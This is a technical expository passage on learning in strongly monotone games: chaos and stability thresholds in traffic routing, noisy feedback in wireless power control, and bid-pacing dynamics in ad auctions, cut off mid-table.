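A road's payoff is minus its travel time. Compare two states of traffic in which the first road's share differs by d. The first road's payoff then differs by −αNd and the second's by βNd. Multiplying these by the changes in the shares, d and −d, and adding up gives

−αNd² − βNd² = −Nd² = −(N/2)‖x′ − x‖²,

because the squared distance between the two pairs of shares is 2d². The game is strongly monotone with λ = N/2.

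This is consistent with the earlier proof that no finite game is strongly monotone. That proof relied on an agent's own mixture not affecting its own payoffs, but here the variable is the whole population's share, which does affect travel times.

If we track groups of drivers separately, the game is no longer strongly monotone. When the roads are identical, half the drivers can always take the first road while the others always take the second, or every driver can choose by tossing a coin. Both are equilibria, with the same traffic on each road. Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2025), in *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games*, prove that with two or more types of driver the game has infinitely many equilibria, all with the same total flow on each road. Lotidis and colleagues describe merely monotone games as a hybrid. This game fits that description because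 the total flow is pulled toward equilibrium, but nothing pulls the groups toward a particular way of dividing it.

Suppose for now that all drivers start with the same mixture and learn at the same rate, so that x describes each driver as well as the population. Their learning then amounts to one learner climbing a hill. Hadikhanloo, Laraki and colleagues (2021), in *Learning in nonatomic games, Part I*, call congestion games with a continuum of agents the most important example of monotone games with a potential, a single function whose slopes are the payoffs. Here the potential is

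−(N/2)[αx² + β(1 − x)²].

Total travel cost is −2N times this function, so the equilibrium at the top of the hill also has the lowest possible total cost.

### The stability threshold

The drivers use multiplicative weights. After each round, they multiply the probability of each road by (1 − ε) raised to the power of its travel time, and then rescale the probabilities to add up to 1. This is exponential weights with γ = ln(1/(1 − ε)), which is 0.105 for ε = 0.1. Substituting the travel times gives

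x becomes x / (x + (1 − x)e^(a(x − b))),  where a = N ln(1/(1 − ε)).

The rule is simpler in terms of the log odds L = ln(x/(1 − x)):

L becomes L − a(x − b).

Near the equilibrium, raising L by a small amount raises x by b(1 − b) times that amount. If the first road's share is off by δ, the next round's error is therefore

δ(1 − ab(1 − b)).

At a = 1/(b(1 − b)), one round removes almost all of the error. At higher values of a, drivers overcorrect and the busier road becomes the quieter one. Traffic still settles if a is below 2/(b(1 − b)), because each overcorrection is smaller than the last. Above that threshold, small errors grow.

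For identical roads the threshold is 8, which is reached at N ≈ 76 when ε = 0.1. The learning rate and the amount of traffic enter the rule only through a, so adding drivers has the same effect as making everyone learn faster. Similarly, adding firms to the Cournot market lowered the safe learning rate.

Chotibut and colleagues prove that, with identical roads, traffic converges to an even split from every interior starting point if a is at most 8. Above 8, almost every starting point leads to a cycle in which the two roads swap traffic each round. In that cycle the log odds change sign every round, so the busier road's share solves

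2 ln(x/(1 − x)) = a(x − ½).

| a | N if ε = 0.1 | N if ε = 0.01 | Share on the busier road | Total travel cost relative to equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| up to 8 | up to 76 | up to 796 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 9 | 85 | 896 | 77.6% | 1.30 |
| 10 | 95 | 995 | 85.5% | 1.50 |
| 12 | 114 | 1,194 | 92.9% | 1.74 |
| 16 | 152 | 1,592 | 97.9% | 1.92 |

A forecast tested on 70 units of traffic can therefore fail at 95, though neither the roads nor the learning rule has changed.

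### The average flow is right and the average cost is wrong

At a = 10, the first road carries 85.5 percent of traffic one day and 14.5 percent the next, so its average share is exactly the equilibrium 50 percent. If ε = 0.1 and times are in minutes, the crowded road takes 40.6 minutes and the other takes 6.9. Over the two days, each road averages 23.7 minutes, which is also its equilibrium travel time.

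But the average trip takes 35.7 minutes, because most drivers are on whichever road is slow that day. A driver who took the same road every day would average 23.7 minutes, so the learners' regret is 12 minutes per trip. This is within the regret bound given for Matching Pennies, because the travel times here are large.

The average share also equals b when the roads differ and traffic follows a more complicated pattern. The reason is the same as in Matching Pennies. With y = L/a, each round changes y by b − x, so the average of x over T rounds differs from b by

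(y at the start − y at the end)/T.

Above the stability threshold, y eventually stays between b − 1 and b. From then on, the average over any 100 rounds is within one percentage point of b. An analyst who checks an equilibrium forecast only against average traffic will therefore conclude after a few months that it is accurate, even if traffic doesn't match it on any single day.

Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Invariant Measures for Chaotic Game Dynamics*, turn this into a general rule for any invariant distribution that gives no weight to the two states with an empty road. Quantities that are linear in x, such as the travel time on either road, average exactly to their equilibrium values. A convex quantity averages to at least its equilibrium value. For total travel cost, Chotibut and colleagues give the exact ratio to the equilibrium cost:

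1 + Var(x)/(b(1 − b)),

where Var(x) is the long-run variance of the first road's share. Regret per round is N times the same variance. Computing either therefore requires the long-run distribution of traffic, and the equilibrium alone gives only a lower bound.

On two identical roads where travel time rises linearly with traffic, learning can at most double the total travel time. If travel time instead rises as the p-th power of traffic, Piliouras and colleagues prove that learning multiplies the total by a factor that approaches 2^p as traffic grows, which is 16 for p = 4. The quantity corresponding to a is then proportional to N^p, so with p = 4 doubling the traffic raises it sixteenfold.

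### Unequal roads and chaos

If b is not one half, more complicated patterns appear as a rises. Chotibut and colleagues simulated b = 0.7, where the threshold is 9.5. As they increased a, traffic first settled into a cycle of two rounds, then one of four, and finally followed no repeating pattern. They prove that for every b other than one half, the rule has a cycle of three rounds once a is large enough. Tien-Yien Li and James Yorke proved that a continuous rule for one variable with such a cycle also has cycles of every other length. It also has an uncountable set of starting points for which any two paths repeatedly come arbitrarily close together and then separate.

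This is called Li-Yorke chaos. It is a weaker finding than it sounds, because the starting points in question may be too rare for anyone ever to observe their paths. If b is a fraction k/n in lowest terms and a is large enough, almost every starting point leads to a single cycle of n rounds, according to a result that Bielawski and colleagues use in the 2026 paper. The cycle follows from the formula for y. When a is very large, the first road is nearly always almost empty or almost full. When it is almost empty, y rises by about b, and when it is almost full, y falls by about 1 − b. For b = 2/5, three rises of 2/5 cancel two falls of 3/5, so almost everyone takes the first road in two rounds out of five. A commuter could learn this pattern, even though the rule is chaotic in Li and Yorke's sense.

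Research on chaos in learning predates these theorems. In 2002, Yuzuru Sato, Eizo Akiyama and J. Doyne Farmer found chaos in continuous-time learning in a version of rock-paper-scissors. In *Multiplicative Weights Update with Constant Step-Size in Congestion Games* (2017), Palaiopanos, Panageas and Piliouras studied a congestion game with two agents and two roads. They found a two-round cycle when the equilibrium was symmetric and chaos in one asymmetric example. Chotibut and colleagues extended the chaos result to every such two-agent game with an asymmetric equilibrium, provided that both agents start alike, and later to large populations. The proofs initially covered multiplicative weights and related rules that always give every action some probability. Piliouras and colleagues have since found chaos under projected gradient steps, in an example where both roads always carry some traffic,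 so the choice of regularizer is not the cause.

### Several long-run distributions

Chaotic traffic, like the weather, can still have a stable long-run distribution. Bielawski and colleagues look for "natural" invariant distributions, which describe the share of time traffic spends in each state in the long run, for a whole range of starting points and not just a few exceptional ones. Their numerical work suggests that there is exactly one near a = 31.047 and b = 0.374875, spread smoothly over one or more intervals. If so, one could forecast how often the first road will be more than 90 percent full, but not on which days.

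Other parameter values have two natural distributions. At a = 26 and b = 0.3868, their simulations show two stable cycles, one of four rounds and one of six. Iterating the rule gives the first road's share in each:

| Cycle | Share of traffic on the first road, round by round | Average share | Total travel cost relative to equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four rounds | 4.5%, 99.7%, 0%, 50.5% | 38.7% | 1.69 |
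| Six rounds | 95.6%, 0%, 15.9%, 98.6%, 0%, 21.9% | 38.7% | 1.75 |

The drivers' starting point determines which cycle they end up in. The cycles have different travel costs, although the game, the equilibrium, the learning rate and the average flow are the same. For *a* between 27 and 27.01, Bielawski and colleagues find evidence of two separate chaotic distributions for suitable values of *b*. The noisy Cournot market had only one invariant distribution, but this game has no noise to move play between the two patterns.

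### Drivers who differ, and drivers who make errors

Real drivers do not all learn at the same rate. Bielawski and colleagues (2025) allow any mix of learning rates and starting points. If everyone learns slowly enough, traffic converges to an equilibrium that depends on the starting point. If the roads differ and everyone learns fast enough, the system is chaotic. The average total flow still converges to b, but the average for one type of driver may converge to a different value. Bielawski and colleagues connect this to W. Brian Arthur's 1994 El Farol bar problem, in which people want to go to a bar only if fewer than, say, 60 percent of the others do. In Arthur's simulations, attendance kept fluctuating but averaged 60 percent.

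The same calculation gives the threshold for mixed populations. If the total share on the first road is too high by δ, driver i's probability of taking that road falls by aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ)δ. Traffic near equilibrium is stable if the average of aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ) over all drivers is below 2. Drivers who nearly always take the same road add almost nothing to this average, however fast they learn. If the two roads are identical and all drivers are close to fifty-fifty, but only half have a = 10 and the rest barely adjust, the average is about 1.25 and the flipping stops.

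Persistent noise has opposite effects depending on whether drivers share it. Suppose all drivers rely on a traffic report that estimates the difference in travel time between the two identical roads, and the report's error has a standard deviation of 2 minutes. With ε = 0.1, a linear approximation shows the first road's share fluctuating by about 5 percentage points at N = 38 and about 12 points at N = 72. The system is stable in both cases, but close to the threshold each error causes a long series of overcorrections.

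Now suppose each driver makes an independent error of the same size. In a large population these errors cancel out in the total, but each driver's own log odds still drift away from everyone else's. As in Matching Pennies, individual mixtures move towards pure actions, with some drivers becoming committed to the first road and others to the second. Committed drivers react less, so at a = 10 the average of aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ) falls below 2 after about 30 rounds, and the flipping between roads dies out. Because of the noise, the equilibrium predicts the overall traffic well but not the behaviour of any one driver.

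### Choosing a safe learning rate

With identical linear roads, drivers can avoid this failure by learning more slowly, with any ε small enough to keep a below 8. But the safe rate depends on the total traffic and on how steeply travel times rise with traffic, which a driver who sees only travel times may not know. Piliouras and colleagues argue that independent agents would need unrealistic knowledge of the whole system to tune their rates this way. That objection applies less to a navigation company that guides most of the traffic and can measure demand.

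Theorists often rescale costs to lie between 0 and 1 before choosing a learning rate. For identical roads this means dividing travel times by N/2, which fixes a at 2γ, or 0.21 for ε = 0.1, however heavy the traffic. Chotibut and colleagues object that this only hides the problem. A regret of 0.01 on the new scale is one percent of the travel time in the worst possible traffic jam, so drivers in a larger city need longer to reduce their regret to a few minutes.

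A vanishing learning rate has the same drawback. If ε falls as 1/√n and N = 10,000, a drops below 8 only after about 1.6 million rounds, or more than 4,000 years of daily commuting. If traffic grows in proportion to √n as well, a may never fall below the threshold. Learning too slowly can also hurt performance. Chotibut and colleagues cite simulations by Appavoo, Gilbert and Tan in which 20 devices chose among three wireless networks. Multiplicative weights and a variant did worse than a simple greedy rule. In a later paper, Appavoo, Gilbert and Tan attributed the variant's poor results to its slow stabilization.

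None of this contradicts the concentration theorem for strongly monotone games. Treat the population as one learner maximizing the potential, and let the noise be negligible. For identical roads, the gradient is at most N/2 in size and λ is also N/2, so the theorem's radius satisfies

R² = γ(N/2)²/(N/2) = a/2.

At a = 10, R is 2.2, but no state of traffic is more than 0.71 from equilibrium, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee. It gives one only when a is below 1. Traffic still converges when a is between 1 and 8, but not when a is above 8. Showing that a game is strongly monotone is therefore not enough to justify an equilibrium forecast. The forecaster must also know how fast the agents learn relative to how steeply their payoffs respond when they all move at once.

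## Transmitters sharing a channel: heavy-tailed, correlated and biased noise

Wireless devices that transmit on the same channel at the same time interfere with one another. In the power-control game, each link (a transmitter and its receiver) has a power budget and divides it among several channels. On a given channel, link n uses power xₙ, and the gain gₘₙ measures how strongly the signal from transmitter m arrives at receiver n. The link's data rate on that channel is

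log₂(1 + gₙₙxₙ/(N₀ + Σₘ≠ₙ gₘₙxₘ)),

where N₀ is the background noise at the receiver. A link's payoff is its total data rate over all channels, so its payoff gradient on one channel is

vₙ = gₙₙ/[ln 2 · (N₀ + Σₘ gₘₙxₘ)],

where the sum now includes the link's own transmitter. The gradient is always positive, so in equilibrium every link spends its whole budget, and the only open question is how to split it. Extra power is worth less on a channel that already carries a lot of power, just as extra output is worth less in a Cournot market with a large supply.

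### How weak the interference has to be

One unit of power from neighbor m lowers link n's gradient gₘₙ/gₙₙ times as much as one unit of the link's own power. The game is strongly monotone if these ratios are small enough. For two links with direct gains of 1 and cross gains of r on every channel, the second derivatives show that the game is strongly monotone exactly when r < 1. If r > 1 and there are two channels, it is an equilibrium for link 1 to use the first channel and link 2 the second, and also for them to swap. The links then face the selection problem of a coordination game.

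Interference from neighbors adds up as the number of links grows. *Optimal Linear Precoding Strategies for Wideband Non-Cooperative Systems based on Game Theory* (2007) shows that there is only one equilibrium if either the interference each receiver receives or the interference each transmitter causes is below a certain limit. A numerical example in *Robust Additively Coupled Games* (2011) uses cross gains below 0.01 to satisfy the paper's monotonicity condition.

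Such conditions can be much stricter than uniqueness requires. *Dynamic Power Allocation Games in Parallel Multiple Access Channels* (2010) proves that when all transmitters send to one common receiver, the equilibrium is unique for almost all channel gains. But that game is not strongly monotone. If one transmitter's signal on a channel weakens and another's strengthens by the same amount at the receiver, every gradient stays the same, so the gradients do not counteract the shift.

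### Bursts of interference under a vanishing learning rate

When cross gains are small, the game itself favors an equilibrium forecast, but the feedback may not. *Heavy-Tailed and Long-Range Dependent Noise in Stochastic Approximation* points out that interference and traffic in wireless networks come in bursts and stay correlated over long periods. The paper has two theorems for strongly monotone games, each of which drops one of the usual assumptions about noise:

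- **Heavy tails.** The errors are independent with mean zero, but their variance is infinite. Only the average of |error|^p is finite, for some p between 1 and 2. After k rounds, the average of (distance from equilibrium)^p is at most proportional to k^−(p−1).
- **Long-range dependence.** The covariance between errors h rounds apart falls only like h^−δ, with δ between 0 and 1, so the covariances add up to infinity. After k rounds, the mean squared distance is at most proportional to k^−δ.

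With independent errors of finite variance, the mean squared distance falls like 1/k, so halving the typical distance takes four times as many rounds. According to the new bounds, it takes eight times as many when p = 1.5 and sixteen times as many when δ = 0.5.

The usual calculation of the mean squared distance fails for both kinds of noise. With heavy tails, each round adds a squared error with infinite mean. With long-range dependence, current play contains past errors that are correlated with the next one, so the cross term in the expanded square no longer averages to zero. The proof therefore splits play into a weighted average of past errors and a remainder. Averaging reduces the errors, and they affect the remainder only through that average.

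Both theorems require a learning rate that shrinks like 1/k, and the paper's experiment also uses one. In the experiment, 12 links share four channels, and each link has a power budget of 1. The direct gains lie between 0.8 and 1.2, the interference gains lie between 0.01 and 0.05, and N₀ is 1. The printed payoff formula omits the link's own power. With all gains at their averages and every link splitting its power evenly, the pull would be 0.79 against a change in how the links share a channel and 1.08 against a change common to all links.

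The links take gradient steps with a learning rate of 1/(k + 1), and after each step they move to the nearest split their budget allows. In one set of runs, the errors follow symmetric stable distributions, whose tails get heavier as the index falls from 2 (Gaussian). Averaged over 1,000 runs, convergence was slower for lower indices, and at index 1 play did not appear to converge. The theorem does not cover index 1, where the errors have no mean. A learning rate of 1/k makes play roughly a running average of the errors, and averaging index-1 errors does not reduce their spread.

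A second set of runs uses Gaussian errors with correlations that decay slowly. In these simulations, errors more than 500 rounds apart are independent, so the noise is not strictly long-range dependent over runs much longer than that.

The experiment also departs from the theorems' assumptions that play is unconstrained and that the gradients are zero at equilibrium, because here the budget binds and the gradients stay positive. The paper describes wireless feedback as typically both heavy-tailed and correlated, but each theorem covers only one of the two.

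The vanishing rate makes the links much less sensitive to heavy-tailed errors. Suppose a link splits its power evenly and overestimates its gradient on one channel by 10. At a constant rate of γ = 0.1, this error alone moves all its power to that channel. With stable errors of index 1.5 and the experiment's noise scale of 0.2, an error this large would affect one of the 12 links about every 37 rounds. At the rate the links use in round 1,000, the error would have to be about 1,000 to have the same effect, and an error that large would occur about once in 37,000 rounds.

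### The same noise at a constant rate

A linear model with one agent shows what each kind of noise does when the learning rate never shrinks. Let z be the agent's distance above its equilibrium action and −λz its gradient. In each round,

z becomes (1 − γλ)z + γ · error.

The numbers that follow illustrate the mechanisms and are not theorems about games in general. For λ = 1 and, except in the stable case, errors with a standard deviation of 1, the long-run results are:

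| Errors | Typical (root-mean-square) distance, γ = 0.1 | Same, γ = 0.01 | Cut in γ that halves the spread | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.23 | 0.071 | 4-fold | The usual cloud around equilibrium |
| Correlation of 0.9 between successive errors | 0.71 | 0.30 | 4-fold | Widens the cloud |
| Covariance of (1 + h)^−½ after h rounds | 0.65 | 0.40 | 16-fold | Widens the cloud |
| Independent, stable with index 1.5 | Infinite | Infinite | 8-fold | Voids the variance bound |
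| Independent, with a mean of 0.3 | 0.38 | 0.31 | 4-fold, but the center stays at 0.3 | Moves the cloud |

The fourth column holds for small learning rates and measures the width of the cloud, which for stable errors means the median distance.

A rule of thumb explains this column. The pull erases an error in about 1/(γλ) rounds, so play reflects γ times the sum of the last 1/(γλ) or so errors. A sum of n independent errors with finite variance grows like n^(1/2), so the spread is proportional to γ · γ^(−1/2) = γ^(1/2). With stable errors of index 1.5, the sum grows like n^(2/3) and the spread shrinks only like γ^(1/3). With long-range dependence, the sum grows like n^(1−δ/2) and the spread shrinks like γ^(δ/2). These are the rates from the two theorems, with γ in place of 1/k.

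### Correlated errors

If successive errors have correlation ρ and the correlation fades geometrically, the long-run variance is

(1 + (1 − γλ)ρ)/(1 − (1 − γλ)ρ)

times what it would be with independent errors. For γλ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9 this is 1.81/0.19, or about 9.5. The bound γσ²/(2λ − γℓ²) from the Cournot case gives a mean squared distance of at most 0.053 here, but the actual value is 0.50. A forecaster who measures only the size of the errors would therefore be far too confident. Errors that tend to alternate in sign have the opposite effect: with ρ = −0.9, the variance is about a tenth of the independent value.

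As γ falls, the factor rises toward (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ) = 19, the sum of the correlations over all past and future rounds. The variance still goes to zero because it remains proportional to γ. Zhang and Xie (2026), in *Steady-State Convergence of Stochastic Approximation*, prove that this sum determines the spread for a broad class of learners with a constant rate. Their result requires that the errors depend on a Markov chain whose dependence on its past decays geometrically, and that the average update bring any two starting points closer together. Gradient steps in a strongly monotone game without limits on actions satisfy the second condition if the gradients do not change too steeply. As γ tends to zero, the deviation of play from equilibrium, divided by √γ, approaches a Gaussian distribution.

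At larger rates the distribution can look very different. Suppose a neighboring transmitter is on half the time and switches on or off with a probability of 5 percent per round. The agent's error is +1 while the neighbor is on and −1 while it is off, so successive errors have a correlation of 0.9. At γ = 0.1, play has time to follow each burst. In a continuous-time approximation, play is within 0.25 of equilibrium in only 16 percent of rounds and more than 0.9 away in 29 percent. Play still averages out to the equilibrium, but that is where it is least likely to be. At γ = 0.01, many bursts average out before play can move far, and the distribution is roughly bell-shaped again.

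### Errors with infinite variance

With stable errors of index 1.5, the mean squared distance is infinite at every learning rate, so the variance bound and Markov's inequality are uninformative. Play can still be close to equilibrium in most rounds. Suppose the errors have a scale that would give a variance of 1 if the index were 2. At γ = 0.1, the median distance is 0.25, but play is more than 1 unit from equilibrium in about 6 percent of rounds, compared with 13 rounds per million with Gaussian errors. Cutting γ to 0.01 reduces the 6 percent only to 1.7 percent.

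Blanchet, Mijatović and Yang (2024), in *Limit Theorems for Stochastic Gradient Descent with Infinite Variance*, prove that for a single learner minimizing a strongly convex function with errors of index α, the fluctuations scale as γ^(1−1/α), up to a slowly varying factor. For constant rates, their result compares the learner's path with the path it would take without noise, as γ tends to zero. They derive a long-run distribution around the minimum only for vanishing rates. The table's entry for stable errors is therefore based on the linear calculation, though it agrees with their scaling.

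In the power game, the budgets bound every distance, so the variance is finite. But a large error can still move a link's whole budget onto one channel, and the link then takes several rounds to recover.

### Biased feedback

If the errors have mean b, the linear model settles around b/λ instead of 0, because the pull cancels the average error only at that point. The learning rate doesn't change this offset, as with the Cournot firms that overestimated their gradients. Similarly, in any strongly monotone game, agents whose feedback is off by a constant vector b behave as if they were playing a different game from the one the forecaster solved, with gradient v + b. Strong monotonicity puts that game's equilibrium within ‖b‖/λ of the original one.

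How far bias moves play depends on its pattern across channels. In the power game with average gains, a link that overestimates its gradient by the same amount on all four channels does not change its split, because it already uses its full power budget. If it overestimates the gradient on only one channel, by 0.1 or about 9 percent, that channel's share of its power rises from 25 to about 35 percent. If all 12 links have this bias on the same channel, the share rises only to 32 percent, because the extra interference makes the channel less attractive.

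Learning agents can have biased feedback for several reasons:

- **Proxy rewards.** A transmitter might maximize the data it sends when its owner cares about the data that arrives. Its feedback can then be exact for the wrong payoff.
- **Delayed outcomes.** In the linear model, delay alone does not move the center, because old feedback is also right on average once play has settled. But a transmitter that ignores late acknowledgements undercounts packets that needed several attempts, and these are most common on crowded channels.
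- **Estimates from the agent's own payoffs.** An agent that doesn't observe its gradient can try slightly more and slightly less power and compare the results. Halving the size of these experiments cuts the bias from curvature to about a quarter, but quadruples the variance due to errors in the measured payoffs.
- **Estimated models of the market.** Hossain, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Strategically Acquire Resources in Competition*, study agents that buy shares or computing time and see only prices. To compute its gradient, each agent must estimate how strongly purchases move the price and work out total demand from that. The equilibrium is unique, but the bound on how much an agent could still gain by deviating has a term proportional to the estimation error. More rounds of learning do not remove this term.

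Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, separate the effects of bias and variance for a constant learning rate γ. They treat the fine-tuning of language models on human preferences as a game in which the players care about risk as well as average success. When this game is strongly monotone, their bound on the squared distance from equilibrium has three parts. The part from the starting point fades geometrically, the part from the variance shrinks with γ, and the part from the bias cannot be removed by reducing γ or playing more rounds.

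The bias in their game comes from small samples, even though each observation is correct. Suppose a payoff is 0 or 2 with equal probability, and a risk-averse player values it at −ln E[e^(−u)], the formula from the coordination game. The exact value is 0.57. If the player replaces the expectation with an average over two observations, the estimate has a mean of 0.78. With one observation, the mean is 1.

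Horwitz and colleagues reduce this bias by estimating it separately and subtracting it from the feedback. In a simulation with 15 observations per gradient, the correction lowered the long-run squared error from about 10⁻⁴ to about 2 × 10⁻⁶. With several hundred observations per gradient, it no longer helped, because the remaining error came mostly from variance.

### Cures for heavy tails can cause bias

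Clipping, a common protection against extreme errors, replaces any feedback above a threshold with the threshold itself. Suppose the error is −0.1 in 99 percent of rounds and +9.9 in the rest, so its mean is zero and its variance is about 1. Clipping feedback at 1 removes most of the effect of the rare large errors but leaves the small negative ones, which moves the center of play by about 0.09.

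Clipping skewed errors can help a fast learner but hurt a slow one. In the linear model at γ = 0.1, clipping reduces the typical distance from equilibrium from 0.23 to about 0.09, because the cloud becomes much narrower. At γ = 0.01, it raises the distance from 0.07 to about 0.09.

*Clipping-Free Nash Equilibrium Seeking in Heavy-Tailed Games via Median-of-Means* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes an alternative in which each agent collects many observations per round, averages them in blocks and uses the median of the block averages. This introduces no systematic bias if the errors are symmetric. Skewed errors make the median differ from the mean, so the method then mixes in some of the ordinary average.

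The test used a strongly monotone game in which ten households choose how much electricity to use and the price contains symmetric heavy-tailed shocks. At a tail index of 1.2 and with a vanishing learning rate, the relative error after 100,000 observations per household was 0.00013 with the median method and 0.00046 with clipping. Clipping with a constant learning rate of 0.005 left an error of 0.0085. Comparing that result with the median method's changes both the learning rate and the treatment of the noise, so it does not show how much of the difference is due to clipping.

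### Unbiased errors that still move the center

Errors that average to zero at every fixed profile can still shift the long-run mean. Suppose the neighbor that switches on and off also changes the strength of the pull, which is 1.2 while it is on and 0.8 while it is off. Because bursts last, play tends to be high while the neighbor is on, when the pull back down is stronger. This moves the mean of play to −0.10 at γ = 0.1 and to −0.017 at γ = 0.01. *Berry–Esseen bounds for stochastic approximation with Markovian noise* (2026) shows that, for the time average of a linear learner, the leading bias disappears if the errors are independent or the pull is constant.

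For smooth gradients, this shift is proportional to γ, as it was with curved demand in the Cournot market. Zhang and Xie show that it can be of order √γ if the average update has a kink at the equilibrium. Suppose the pull toward the equilibrium has slope 1 above it and slope 2 below it, and the errors are independent. The mean of play is then about 0.05 too high at γ = 0.1 and 0.017 too high at γ = 0.01, so the shift shrinks only as fast as the width of the cloud. They find such kinks in Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action from experience, when two actions are tied for best.

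## Advertising auctions: bidding agents and an equilibrium that moves

Unlike the games in the cases so far, advertising markets change while the agents learn, because traffic rises and falls over the day, campaigns start and end, and advertisers switch to new bidding software.

Most of the bidding is automated. Whenever someone opens a page, the website auctions the chance to show that person an advertisement (an "impression"), and one campaign may enter thousands or millions of such auctions. Afiouni and Kroer (2026), in *Convergence of Pacing Dynamics in Second-Price Auction Markets*, describe the usual arrangement, in which the advertiser chooses a budget, an audience and a value per click, and the platform bids on its behalf. The software calculates the value of an impression by multiplying the value per click by the predicted probability of a click. It then scales that value by a multiplier,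 which it learns and which is the same in every auction. If the advertiser has set a budget, the multiplier lies between 0 and 1. The software lowers it when spending runs ahead of plan and raises it when spending falls behind.

Other advertisers set a return target, such as paying at most $2 per purchase. *Complex Dynamics in Autobidding Systems* (Paes Leme, Piliouras and colleagues, 2024) describes how the software then tries to win as much value as possible without paying more in total than the target allows. Suppose three impressions are each worth 10 cents to an advertiser after adjusting for its target, and the highest rival bids are 6, 12 and 15 cents. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. With a multiplier of 1, the advertiser bids 10 cents and wins only the first impression, for 6 cents. At 1.3 it bids 13 cents and wins two, paying 18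 cents for 20 cents' worth. At 1.6 it bids 16 cents and wins all three, but pays 33 cents for 30 cents' worth. The software raises the multiplier while value exceeds payments and lowers it when payments exceed value, which brings it to the range between 1.2 and 1.5.

Both kinds of software adjust their multipliers in something like gradient steps, with the gap between target and result as feedback. An equilibrium is a set of multipliers at which all the adjustments stop.

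### The Kelly auction and the auctions in actual use

In a Kelly auction, buyers split a divisible resource, such as a day's advertising time on a website, in proportion to their bids. Buyer i pays its bid xᵢ and receives the share xᵢ/Q, where Q = c + x₁ + … + x_N and the constant c > 0 keeps part of the resource back. If the whole resource is worth gᵢ to buyer i, its payoff and gradient are

uᵢ = gᵢxᵢ/Q − xᵢ  and  vᵢ = gᵢ(Q − xᵢ)/Q² − 1.

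Lotidis and colleagues list this game among the standard strongly monotone ones. To check this for buyers with the same value g, change the bids by small amounts δᵢ that add up to D. Multiplying each change in gradient by δᵢ and adding up gives

−(g/Q³)[Q(Σδᵢ² + D²) − 2DΣxᵢδᵢ] ≤ −(gc/Q³)Σδᵢ²,

because the bids add up to Q − c, so 2DΣxᵢδᵢ is at most (Q − c)(Σδᵢ² + D²). Budgets put a ceiling on Q, which keeps the pull above a positive minimum. If the buyers' values differ, the result holds once each gradient is divided by the buyer's value. Without that weighting, it can fail for two buyers if one values the resource more than about 14 times as much as the other.

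With two buyers, c = 1, and g = 4.5, each buyer bids 1 in equilibrium and gets a third of the resource. Near the equilibrium, the pull back toward it is 0.5 when the bids move apart by equal amounts in opposite directions, and 0.83 when they move together by the same amount.

Search engines and social networks mostly sell each impression whole to the highest bidder, who pays its own bid in a first-price auction or the next-highest bid in a second-price one. Neither format is strongly monotone in general. In a single auction, a slightly higher bid either leaves the winner unchanged or transfers the entire impression, so payoffs jump. Averaging over many different impressions smooths out the jumps, but that alone does not make a second-price auction strongly monotone.

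Suppose an advertiser values every impression at 10 cents and its only rival always bids 2 cents. The advertiser wins every auction and pays 2 cents each time if its multiplier is above 0.2, and wins nothing if it is below. With a budget of 1.5 cents per auction, an advertiser using a multiplier of 0.9 is over budget, but lowering the multiplier to 0.3 doesn't reduce its spending. If the rival bids 1 percent more, the advertiser's spending rises by 1 percent.

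Afiouni and Kroer identify a condition that rules this out, which they call own-spend dominance. It holds when a small percentage change in a bidder's own multiplier affects its spending more than changes of up to the same percentage in all its rivals' multipliers combined. If the condition holds throughout the relevant range, there is only one equilibrium, and software that reacts to expected spending converges to it when using a small constant learning rate.

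First-price auctions always meet the condition. If everyone bids 1 percent more, each bidder's spending also rises by 1 percent. Rivals' higher bids can only reduce a bidder's spending, by taking impressions from it, so raising the bidder's own multiplier by 1 percent would, by itself, raise its spending by at least 1 percent. *Pacing Equilibria in Abstract Mechanisms* (2026) extends an earlier proof of convergence in first-price auctions to a wider class of mechanisms in which payments rise enough when all bids rise together.

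In second-price auctions, the condition holds only if a bidder often wins narrowly. When a rival raises its bid, the bidder then pays more for some impressions and loses others, and the two effects on its spending partly cancel. The price increases that these losses don't offset must account for less than half of the bidder's spending. Afiouni and Kroer show that this holds in a standard model of click rates if every type of impression attracts enough rivals with similar bids.

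Real bidding software works from individual payments, which are a noisy measure of expected spending. With this noise, Afiouni and Kroer prove convergence only when the learning rate shrinks to zero and the market does not change.

### Games that settle and games that drift

*Multi-agent online learning in time-varying games* (Duvocelle, Mertikopoulos and colleagues, 2018) studies games that can change from round to round, using the Kelly auction as an example. The value gᵢ of a day's advertising depends on how many people visit the website that day, so the equilibrium bids change with the traffic. The buyers don't know the current game and see only noisy gradients. They update their bids by mirror descent, which is closely related to regularized learning and includes projected gradient steps.

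Suppose the game settles over time, so that its gradients approach those of a limit game in which the pull between any two different profiles is positive. Suppose also that the gap between the two games' gradients shrinks at least as fast as some power of 1/t. If feedback is unbiased with bounded variance and learning rates are proportional to 1/t, play converges to the limit game's equilibrium with probability 1. The decreasing learning rates damp the error from the changing game just as they damp noise.

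A game that keeps changing has no final equilibrium, and one can only ask how closely play follows the current one. Let V(T) be the total distance that the equilibrium travels in T rounds. Duvocelle and colleagues prove that if every round's game is strongly monotone and V(T) grows no faster than T^r for some r < 1, learning rates proportional to t^(−(1−r)/3) keep the average squared distance from the moving equilibrium below a multiple of

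T^(−(1−r)/3).

Play therefore tracks the equilibrium more and more closely, though perhaps slowly. If the total distance the equilibrium moves grows like √T, the bound on the average squared distance between play and equilibrium takes 64 times as many rounds to halve.

The condition r < 1 means that the equilibrium must move less and less per round on average. A market with a regular daily cycle does not meet this condition. As r approaches 1, the recommended learning rate approaches a constant and the bound stops shrinking, so a steadily moving equilibrium needs a separate calculation.

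### How fast to learn when the equilibrium keeps moving

Take a single agent whose equilibrium action moves by d per round in a constant direction. Each round, the agent closes a fraction γλ of the gap and the equilibrium opens it by another d. The two balance when the gap is

d/(γλ).

Noise adds a spread of about √(γσ²/(2λ)), as in the Cournot market. The mean squared distance is therefore about

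d²/(γ²λ²) + γσ²/(2λ).

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best learning rate,

γ = (4d²/(λσ²))^(1/3).

For d = 0.001 and λ = σ = 1, this is about 0.016:

| Learning rate γ | Lag | Spread due to noise | Typical distance from the current equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
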